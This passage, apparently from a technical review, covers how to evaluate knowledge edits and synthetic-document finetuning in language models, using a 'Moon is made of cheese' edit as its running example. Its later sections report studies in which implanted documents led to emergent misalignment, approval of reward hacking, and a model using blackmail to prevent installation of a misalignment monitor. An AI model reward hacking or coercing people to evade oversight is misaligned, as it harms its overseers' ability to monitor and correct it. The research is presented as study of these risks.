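That paper introduced CounterFact as a harder test. Each edit comes with about ten neighbourhood prompts on other subjects that share the original answer. For the Moon edit, these might concern Mars, Mercury and the asteroid Vesta, and the model passes if it gives "rock" a higher probability than "cheese". Ordinary finetuning had reduced the score on the random facts by only one point, but it reduced the neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 40.4 per cent.

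Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that these prompts still missed a common failure. They used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in GPT-2 medium. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model then completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their stricter version, CounterFact+, states the edit before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The Moon is made of cheese. Mars is made of". These are the percentages of prompts that GPT-J passed, with one edit at a time:

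| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

ROME and MEMIT seemed to do almost no damage on the original prompts, but they did much worse than limited finetuning on the stricter CounterFact+ prompts. The unedited model also scored 20 points lower on CounterFact+ than on the original prompts, perhaps because a model tends to repeat a word it has just read, so a low score on CounterFact+ is only partly due to the edit.

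### Testing what follows from the edit

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts ask only about facts that should stay the same. The RippleEdits benchmark, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also tests facts that should change. It has six criteria, which would apply to the Moon as follows:

| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which body in the solar system is made of cheese? | The Moon |
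| Compositionality I, using a fact about the new answer | What liquid is the Moon's main material made from? | Milk |
| Compositionality II, reaching the subject through another fact | What is the body that Neil Armstrong walked on made of? | Cheese |
| Subject aliasing | What is Luna made of? | Cheese |
| Preservation | What is the Moon made of besides cheese? | Rock, if the edit added cheese without replacing the rock |
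| Relation specificity | How wide is the Moon? | About 3,475 kilometres |

Results varied greatly between criteria. Scores on subject aliasing were at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. On logical generalization, ROME scored 53.8 per cent with GPT-J when the edited facts came from random entries in a knowledge base, but only 5.5 per cent when they concerned popular subjects. The Moon is a popular subject, so the facts implied by an edit about it may be especially hard to change.

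In at least 68 per cent of the failures examined, the edited model declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant instead of returning to its original answer. A test of the Moon edit should therefore record whether each failure is "rock", a refusal or something else. "Rock" suggests that the edit didn't affect the model's answer to that question, while nonsense suggests that the edit damaged the model.

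RippleEdits accepts an answer if the expected words appear anywhere in the first 20 tokens, so "The Moon is not made of cheese" would pass a test for "cheese". It also leaves out edits that failed and questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the benchmark on models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Between 18 and 99 of its 100 edits succeeded, depending on the model and method. The paper cautions against comparing the remaining scores because they come from different sets of edits. Someone comparing several values of λ for the Moon edit should ask every version the same questions and count failed edits as failures.

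RippleEdits stays within two steps of the edited fact. Its creators acknowledged that it doesn't check whether changing the capital of France affects the population of Poland. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, extended the range to five steps. They built a graph of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are connected if they share a person, place or thing. In such a graph, the Moon might lead to Neil Armstrong, then to Purdue University and then to Indiana. For each edit they tested up to 30 facts at every distance d, keeping only those that the model had answered correctly, and calculated

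flip rate = F_d / C_d

where C_d is the number of facts kept and F_d is the number that the model then got wrong. They also asked 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage. Answers flipped even at five steps, and more often when the correct answer was a popular one. The unrelated questions about the Moon edit should therefore include some with well-known answers, such as Paris or Einstein.

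### Letting the model write its own answer

Testers should word each question the same way before and after the edit, and let the model write its own answer. Many editing papers have instead used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer and checks whether it predicts the next one. If the expected answer is "cheddar cheese", a model that would have said "rock" is still given "cheddar" and may well continue with "cheese". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method scored lower when the model wrote its own answer than under teacher forcing, especially the weaker methods.

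More recent tests use free generation. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) applies it to ten editing methods, using questions about a different relation of the edited subject. It measures how much of the model's original correct knowledge survives. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both kinds of score and adds multiple-choice and multi-step questions. It measures general abilities with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs standard benchmarks, while *SCAN* (2026) uses MMLU. Someone editing Gemma 3 1B could also use the harness, preferably with at least one task where the model has to write, since multiple-choice questions can't reveal incoherent text.

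The editor also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 locality questions from a standard dataset. Its answers agreed with the dataset's only 33 per cent of the time. Within that third, the model's preferred tokens matched the expected wording exactly in only 0.5 per cent of cases, because a strict match counts "MIT" as wrong when the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Scoring an edited model this way therefore mostly measures what it didn't know before the edit and how it words its answers.

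The unedited model's answers are a better reference. Li and colleagues measured ALOE's locality by counting how often the edited model gave the same answer as before to out-of-scope prompts. For the Moon edit, the editor should also record accuracy, because a changed answer may be an improvement. It also helps to count how often "cheese" appears where it doesn't belong. If the unedited model wrongly says that Io is made of ice and the edited model says cheese, the edit has spread even though accuracy hasn't changed.

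### Changes too small to flip an answer

An edit can weaken an answer without replacing it. Suppose the model gives "rock" a probability of 0.80 after "Mars is made of" before the edit and 0.60 afterwards. Its answer is still "rock", so accuracy doesn't change. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the KL divergence of the edited model from the original is

0.80 ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.40) ≈ 0.09

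The probability of "rock" shows whether the model is losing a particular fact, while KL divergence also detects changes that the tester didn't anticipate. After the Louvre edit, for example, mentioning the Louvre raised the score of "Vatican" as well as "Rome". A test that compared only "Paris" with "Rome" would have missed the rise in "Vatican".

Liu and colleagues tested how well these measures detect a known difference in damage. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct in a single batch and varied λ, the weight of the penalty that protects other knowledge. The last two columns show the percentage of neighbourhood prompts that passed CounterFact's two-answer comparison and the percentage whose most likely next token stayed the same.

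| λ | KL divergence | Two-answer comparison | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 89.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 0.552 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting of 15,000, the standard score fell by less than two points, but the model's most likely next token changed on almost a quarter of the prompts. Some of those changes may be harmless, such as starting an answer with "the". The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. In the same kind of test, AlphaEdit and MEMIT were within a point of each other on the two-answer comparison, but the top token stayed the same on 71.2 per cent of prompts with AlphaEdit and 76.8 per cent with MEMIT.

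Liu and colleagues measured KL only at the end of each question, which leaves out the rest of the answer. An editor can also run both models over a few hundred ordinary passages and average the KL at every token. Since ordinary text rarely mentions the Moon or cheese, it helps to average astronomy passages, food passages and everything else separately. A higher average for food passages would suggest that the edit has changed how the model uses the word "cheese".

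### Long answers and who grades them

Short answers don't show whether the model stays consistent with the new fact or brings it into other topics, so the editor should also ask for a few paragraphs on subjects such as the Moon's history, the geology of Mars and how to make Brie. *EtCon* (2025) grades everything the edited model writes until it stops on its own, which can reveal incoherent or irrelevant text as well as wrong answers.

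In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), another language model grades each full answer from 0 to 5. It writes a brief rationale first and gives the lower score if unsure. An answer that starts with the new fact but then retracts it and returns to the original fact gets a 0, even though a search for the word "cheese" would have passed it.

According to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), language-model judges can be biased when they compare a long response with an expected answer of fewer than five tokens, and they have access only to the text. For the Moon edit, the judge should have the whole universe context instead of the single word "cheese". To check the judge, a person should grade a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

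Automatic scores for writing quality can also mislead. CounterFact measures consistency by comparing the edited model's text about a subject with reference texts about things that have the new property. If the edit were that the Moon is made of cheese, the reference texts would be about cheese, so an essay on the Moon could score well by reading like an article about cheese. ROME and limited finetuning had almost identical fluency scores on GPT-2 XL, but 15 volunteers who compared samples found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

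### Asking in other languages

If a model is edited to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, the change should hold in every language, but an edit made in English might not change the answer in German. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited CounterFact facts in English on Llama 3.1 8B and then tested the edits in five languages. The scores are the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the original.

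| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |

AlphaEdit's edits mostly carried over to German but much less to the other languages. ROME's formula, given earlier, helps to explain the pattern. The key k₂ for "Moon" in another language receives this fraction of the change made at the English key k₁:

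k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Verma and colleagues found that this fraction peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. Even when the edit reaches the other language, it may not make the change needed to produce the new answer there.

ROME scored higher in German than in English. The reason may be that Llama was less sure of the original answers in German, which would make them easier to change. This is a reason to test the unedited model in every language. For the Moon edit, the German questions should cover Mars and cheese as well as the Moon. The tester should also record whether the model writes "Käse" or puts the English word "cheese" into a German sentence, since using the English word would suggest that the edit promotes a particular token.

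### Controls

If the edited model's answers about Mars change, the new belief about cheese may not be the cause, because training or disturbing a model in any way can change some of its answers. Four controls help to separate the possible causes.

To check whether the method itself causes damage, the experimenter can repeat the edit with a true fact. For the steering map, this means replacing "cheese" with "rock" in the target sentences and refitting the map with the same settings. If the new map disrupts answers about Mars just as much, the damage comes from the method and not from the false fact. For a trained model, it is better to use a true fact that the model doesn't know, because training on something it already knows may hardly change the weights.

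**A random intervention of equal size.** The random map suggested earlier for testing the cheese answers is also useful here. The experimenter makes 19 random maps, matches their strength to the cheese map's on ordinary text, and runs the same questions with each one. If the cheese map were no different from the random ones, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage. For weight edits, the comparison needs random changes to the same matrices, scaled in the same way.

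For an edit made by training, the control is a second copy of the model trained for the same number of steps on neutral text that doesn't involve the Moon or cheese. For each new fact, Zhang and colleagues trained on 150 question-and-answer pairs about it, 400 neutral factual pairs and 100 pairs from other domains. A control could replace the 150 pairs about the new fact with more neutral pairs, which would show how many answers flip because of the training alone.

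The experimenter asks both the edited and unedited models for the capital of Peru, with and without the sentence "The Moon rose at nine last night" before the question, and compares how much the sentence harms each model's answers. In the CounterFact+ results, ROME's score on GPT-J fell by 46 points when the prompt began with the edited statement, and the unedited model's fell by 20, so the edit accounts for the other 26. Using a sentence that doesn't claim the Moon is cheese also separates the effect of mentioning the Moon from that of stating something false.

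### Reading the results of 200 questions

Suppose the unedited model answers 180 of 200 questions about similar objects correctly. After the edit, 16 of those answers become wrong and 4 previously wrong answers become right, leaving 168 correct. Accuracy falls 6 points, from 90 to 84 per cent. The flip rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, is 16/180, or about 9 per cent.

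The exact sign test considers only the 20 answers that switched between right and wrong. If the edit were equally likely to switch an answer in either direction, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would be

p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 20 could have become right, and the 2 in front allows for an equally uneven split the other way. A split this uneven is unlikely to arise by chance, but the size of the drop is uncertain, with an approximate 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 10.3 points.

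Asking both models the same questions makes the test more sensitive. If the scores of 180 and 168 had come from two different sets of 200 questions, p would be about 0.07. Asking more questions also makes the test more sensitive. With only 50 questions and the same proportions, 4 answers would become wrong and 1 would become right, and p would be 0.375.

If an edit makes ten of 200 answers wrong and corrects ten others, accuracy stays the same even though a tenth of the answers changed, so a report should give both counts. The sign test, which compares the two counts, requires keeping the questions that the unedited model got wrong. If the experimenter drops them, as RippleEdits and Zhang and colleagues do, answers can only get worse, and the flip rate has to be compared with a control's.

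An edit may have spread even if the test finds no changed answers. If the edit changes a proportion r of answers in general, the probability of seeing no changes in 200 questions is (1 − r)²⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.015, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. With 50 questions, the true rate could be almost 6 per cent.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Twenty rewordings of "What is Mars made of?" will tend to change together, so they should count as one question. Testing several groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. In five of the groups in the table, answers should generally stay the same. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm across those five at 5 per cent requires a p below 0.01 in each, so 0.012 is slightly too high. The experimenter can avoid this stricter threshold by naming one main group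 in advance.

The sign test can also compare the edited model with a control. Suppose the control, a model given neutral training, answers 170 questions correctly. Only the edited model is wrong on 9 questions, and only the control is wrong on 7. The test then gives a p of about 0.80, so there would be little reason to attribute the 6-point fall to the cheese edit.

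## Collateral changes that have been measured

Several groups have trained models on false facts and then measured what else changed. None of the measurements below were taken during steering, so they apply more directly to edits written into the weights, including distilled ones, than to temporary edits such as the cheese-Moon map.

### Telling true statements from false ones

Training on one falsehood might make a model worse at recognising others. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this on two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters). The experimenter used SDF to implant one egregious falsehood in each copy of a model: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the claim that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, or the claim that the result of a calculation depends on where someone does it.

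A truth probe then scored 40 simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of true and false statements at the middle layer. The gap in the table is the probe's average probability for true statements minus its average for false ones.

| Training data | Examples | Gap, 3B | True statements, 8B | False statements, 8B | Gap, 8B |
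|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cakes | 40,000 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Calculations that vary by place | 80,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 80,000 | not tested | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 80,000 | not tested | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | not tested | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

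All six false-fact runs narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements, by an average of 0.08 on the 3B model and 0.15 on the 8B model. Fitting a new probe to the trained model didn't remove the effect. On the 8B model, the probe gave true statements lower scores, while on the 3B model it gave false statements higher ones. The two groups remained far apart on both models.

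The mathematics control makes it hard to accept the experimenter's conclusion that false facts specifically cause the loss. It narrowed the gap by 0.13, more than the cake documents did, without teaching anything false. The experimenter bases the conclusion on the two sets of ordinary conversations, which left the gap unchanged, and suggests that the change of domain explains the mathematics result. But the same explanation could apply to the false-fact runs, which used articles and reports while the two neutral controls used conversations. On the 8B model, the loss also grew with the number of documents. The experiment lacks a control that uses the same number of synthetic documents, in a similar style, about true facts.

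The same probes scored statements that the new fact makes more likely. For example, if astronomers found a dwarf planet, schools might have updated their science curricula. These statements became more probable in all three experiments on the 3B model, but only for the claim about calculations on the 8B model, even though the probability of the implanted fact rose every time. Scores on unrelated statements also changed more on the 3B model than on the 8B model.

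Strong prior beliefs were no more resistant to change than weak ones. Among the related statements, those that started with very low probabilities tended to rise the most, and those that started with very high probabilities tended to fall the most. The unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, which suggests that random error in the probe did not cause this pattern, since it should have affected them too.

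Implanted facts don't always spread far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) used SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on practical tasks. This doesn't rule out a general change in the model, which the next test is meant to detect.

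### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic documents contain many invented details. A news report about a cheese mine on the Moon, for example, needs a named mining company. The trained model should treat that company as real, since the universe context includes it, but it shouldn't start to believe in other companies that don't exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this failure "reality drift" in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*.

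Their test puts a name into an unfinished answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compares the model's probabilities for the next word:

p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

The list includes names of real things such as penicillin, names from famous fiction such as the Millennium Falcon, and names like "tavoxidine" that the researchers made up. Reality separation is the average p(real) for real things minus the average for made-up ones. The unedited Qwen3-14B scored about 87 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

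Most of the experiments used documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour, such as promoting animal welfare. On average across four behaviours, this training cut the separation from 87.4 to 31.4 on Qwen3-14B and from 78.0 to 22.6 on Llama 3.3 70B. The trained Qwen models gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent, and Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance, up from 1 per cent.

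False facts damaged this ability less, but still considerably. The next table gives averages over five false facts, each implanted in Qwen3-14B.

| Version | Belief in the new fact | Reality separation | Ability benchmarks | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the chat model | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| SDF on the chat model, stopped early | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
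| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

Decisiveness measures how firmly the model prefers one thing to another. Nutter and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a probability P that it prefers one item to the other, and averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs. A score of 65.3 corresponds to a typical preference of about 83 to 17, and a score of 30.6 to about 65 to 35. A false fact about one subject therefore weakened the model's preferences across the whole list.

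The last row comes from the method the paper proposes. Grafting runs SDF on the base model, the version without chat training, records the change in its weights, Δ, and adds that change to the chat model:

θ_grafted = θ_chat + Δ

The graft implanted the new facts a little less strongly than ordinary SDF did. To check whether the weaker edit fully explained the smaller damage, Nutter and colleagues compared the graft with an early checkpoint of the ordinary SDF run that believed the new facts about as strongly as the grafted model. That checkpoint was still much worse than the graft on every measure of damage.

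A good part of the damage therefore seems to depend on which checkpoint receives the training. In another experiment that supports this, they trained the Qwen3-14B base model on the animal-welfare documents and then gave it chat training. It was about 95 per cent sure that the organisations in the documents were real, as were the versions edited by SDF after chat training and by grafting. But its p(real) for unrelated made-up names was only 5 points above a control's. A model can evidently believe in the invented organisations without coming to believe in others. Their chat training used only 200,000 examples, a small fraction of what a commercial model receives, so the result may not fully carry over to commercial models.

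Sutradhar and Roger ran the same kind of test on 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained by SDF on a single false fact. They also ran it on their prompt-conditioned model, which learned to treat whatever fact appears in a tag as true.

| Model | Separation from invented names | Separation from famous fiction | p(real) of invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| SDF on one fact, average | 62.0 | 92.5 | 34.3 |
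| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 84.2 | 98.5 | 11.6 |

The single-fact models still recognised real things, but they now gave invented names such as "orrenite", supposedly a mineral, about a one-in-three chance of being real. They had little trouble identifying Hogwarts, which appeared in the pretraining data, as fictional.

Prompt-conditioned training kept most of the ability, even though it used nearly 500,000 documents and each single-fact model saw only 10,000. So the amount of false text can't be what determines the damage. The ability may have survived because every document in the larger set followed a tag stating its fact, which gave the model a cue for when to treat such claims as true. But the training mixture also included true facts and ordinary chats answered by the original model, and Sutradhar and Roger did not test these components separately.

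There is some evidence that the short masked tag Slocum and colleagues put in front of each synthetic document reduces drift. Nutter and colleagues left it out of their main runs on hidden behaviours. Adding it cut the average p(real) of made-up names from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, but it also weakened the intended behaviour by about 13 points. An editor who wants a model to treat the Moon as cheese in every conversation may have to accept more drift than one who is content with a weaker belief.

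Truth probes on the same models gave slightly different results. On Qwen3-14B, the probe's separation between real and made-up things fell from 30.0 to 9.7 after training on the hidden behaviours. Most of that fall came from real things, whose average score dropped from 76 to 60, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. In the word test, most of the change came from the made-up names. The distinction weakened on both measures, but for different reasons, so an editor should report the scores for real and made-up things separately.

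### Conduct on unrelated questions

Training a model on harmful advice in one narrow field can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on false but harmless answers can have the same effect.

The researchers started with questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model rated each answer's wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer was Madrid, and a level 5 answer was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked it unrelated questions. Among the copies trained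 on arithmetic answers, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme. In all four fields, the less the original model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned the trained copy became.

In open conversation, these models gave answers as wrong as those they had been trained on, but in a multiple-choice version of the questions, they still assigned more probability to the true answer than to the false ones.

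Because a realistic edit would not involve teaching a model thousands of absurdities, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues turned to single facts. They chose 12 for which Qwen3.6-27B clearly preferred the true version, including the result of the Brexit referendum. For each fact, a system prompt told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, for example as if Britain had voted to remain, and never to admit that the claim was false. They then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the answers. This is close to distilling a prompted teacher, except that the student learns from the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. Of all the studies here, this one is the most similar to a distilled edit.

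They then used a truth probe to calculate how much of the original belief was left:

surviving belief = (m_true − m_false) / s

Here m_true and m_false are the average probe scores for statements of the true fact and the implanted false one, and s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive value means that the model still represents the true fact as truer than the implanted one, regardless of its output. A negative value means that it represents the implanted one as truer.

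All 12 models asserted their false fact, but those with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another. With only 12 facts, these figures are uncertain, and an approximate 95 per cent interval for the second is 0.35 to 0.93. The model trained on a false claim about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict, and the paper appears to exclude it from the 0.96 figure.

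A correlation across facts can't show that the leftover belief causes the misconduct. Facts that are harder to edit may differ in other ways, such as how absurd the training answers sound, and the researchers didn't vary the leftover belief while holding everything else fixed.

Their comparison of two ways to present the same false fact comes closer to an experiment. The second version's system prompt described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. Models trained on the resulting answers were less misaligned than those from the first version for 11 of the 12 facts. If the two versions were equally harmful, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.006. The false fact also scored as truer than the real one in most of these models.

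Even so, belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at the same level of surviving belief, the models trained on the coherent story were still less misaligned. The first system prompt had explicitly asked for incorrect answers, and the models may have learned some of that intent from the resulting text. Harm filters did not help identify the riskier version. A safety classifier and a language-model judge each flagged at most about 2 per cent of any false-fact dataset, though both flagged most of a set of bad medical advice.

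The claim that the Moon is made of cheese is absurd enough to be hard to implant, so a student could learn to answer "cheese" while a probe still scores "rock" higher. An editor who distils from a prompted teacher can reduce this risk with little extra effort by giving the teacher the full universe context instead of telling it to pretend. This advice is an inference from one model and one kind of training, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test SDF.

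### Effects that appear only after more training

An edited model may look normal until someone trains it again. In the clearest case, Jose and Stastny taught Llama 3.3 70B to approve of reward hacking. The edited model passed the belief tests, but once they rewarded it for hacking, it became more misaligned than an unedited model, scoring worse on all ten parts of their misalignment measure.

Some of the harm was present before that later training began. In one scenario, the model learns that a company is about to install a monitoring system that could detect misalignment, and finds information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. The SDF model acted badly in this scenario more often than the original model, and changing the amount of ordinary text mixed with the documents did not reduce this. The usual remedy is to tell the model during the later training that reward hacking is acceptable.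 One version of that instruction worked unreliably on the SDF model, even though it repeated what the documents had taught.

Their experiment with ethical views is more worrying for anyone testing an edit. They trained the same model on about 19,000 documents that described models which exploit scoring flaws as favouring consequentialist ethics, the view that results determine what is right. The model's answers to moral questions became markedly more consequentialist only after later training taught it to exploit such flaws. A test run straight after the edit would have found almost no change, because the link the documents created between exploiting flaws and consequentialism had no effect until then.

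Documents saying that the Moon is made of cheese could create links of this kind by accident. If many of them described believers as brave sceptics of official science, later training that made the model more sceptical might also strengthen its belief about the Moon, or strengthening the belief might make it more sceptical. Nobody has tested this for a plain fact. An editor can at least check the documents for traits that keep appearing beside the new fact, and repeat the main tests after any further training.

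### What ability benchmarks miss

Several of these changes would have been hard to detect with standard benchmarks. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, single-fact training cut reality separation by a third, while scores on MMLU, GPQA (difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic) stayed within noise of the original model's. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report abilities in detail for two facts, and for both, MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the unedited model's. But the edited models scored 5 to 8 points lower on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, than models trained on the true version of the fact.

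A score that falls is informative, but it doesn't track the other kinds of damage. Nutter and colleagues' results on Qwen3-14B show the two coming apart:

| Documents | Loss of reality separation | Loss on ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviours | 56.0 | 5.6 |
| False facts | 19.9 | 15.3 |

Choosing between these models by benchmark score would favor the ones that had lost most of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. An average can also hide a collapse in one skill. When Nutter and colleagues used SDF on a version of Qwen3-14B they had chat-trained themselves, its average over general knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use stayed at 38, while its GSM8K score fell from 82 to 3.

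The questions on a multiple-choice exam are about real things and come with a few prepared answers. None of them is about whether orrenite exists, and none gives the model an opportunity for blackmail.

Benchmark scores sometimes drop too. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report on their use of SDF at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They had not been tracking general abilities, but when a reader asked, they ran IFEval and a harder version of MMLU on some of their models and found that performance had dropped. Between 2 and 10 per cent of outputs from one model, gpt-oss-120b, also trailed off into random tokens or text resembling a web page, apparently because the model had become less able to end an answer. Kimi K2.5 had almost no such trouble. Their recipe left out the masked tag, and sometimes the ordinary web pages, to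 make the implanted fact come up more readily, which may have added to the damage.

Reality drift has the best support of the changes described here. Nutter and colleagues found it in four model families, up to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Sutradhar and Roger found it separately using their own facts and documents. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested their wrongness levels again on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B and got similar results, but they tested their 12 single-fact edits on only one model. Nobody seems to have replicated the LessWrong study of true and false statements, or Jose and Stastny's result on later training, which comes from one model and one set of coding problems.

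Apparently no comparable result exists for a steered model. The test with invented names would be the easiest to try on Herasymenko's steered Gemma, because it needs only the probabilities of two words. It should compare a run with the map on to a run with the map off, and the names should include a few minerals and cheeses.
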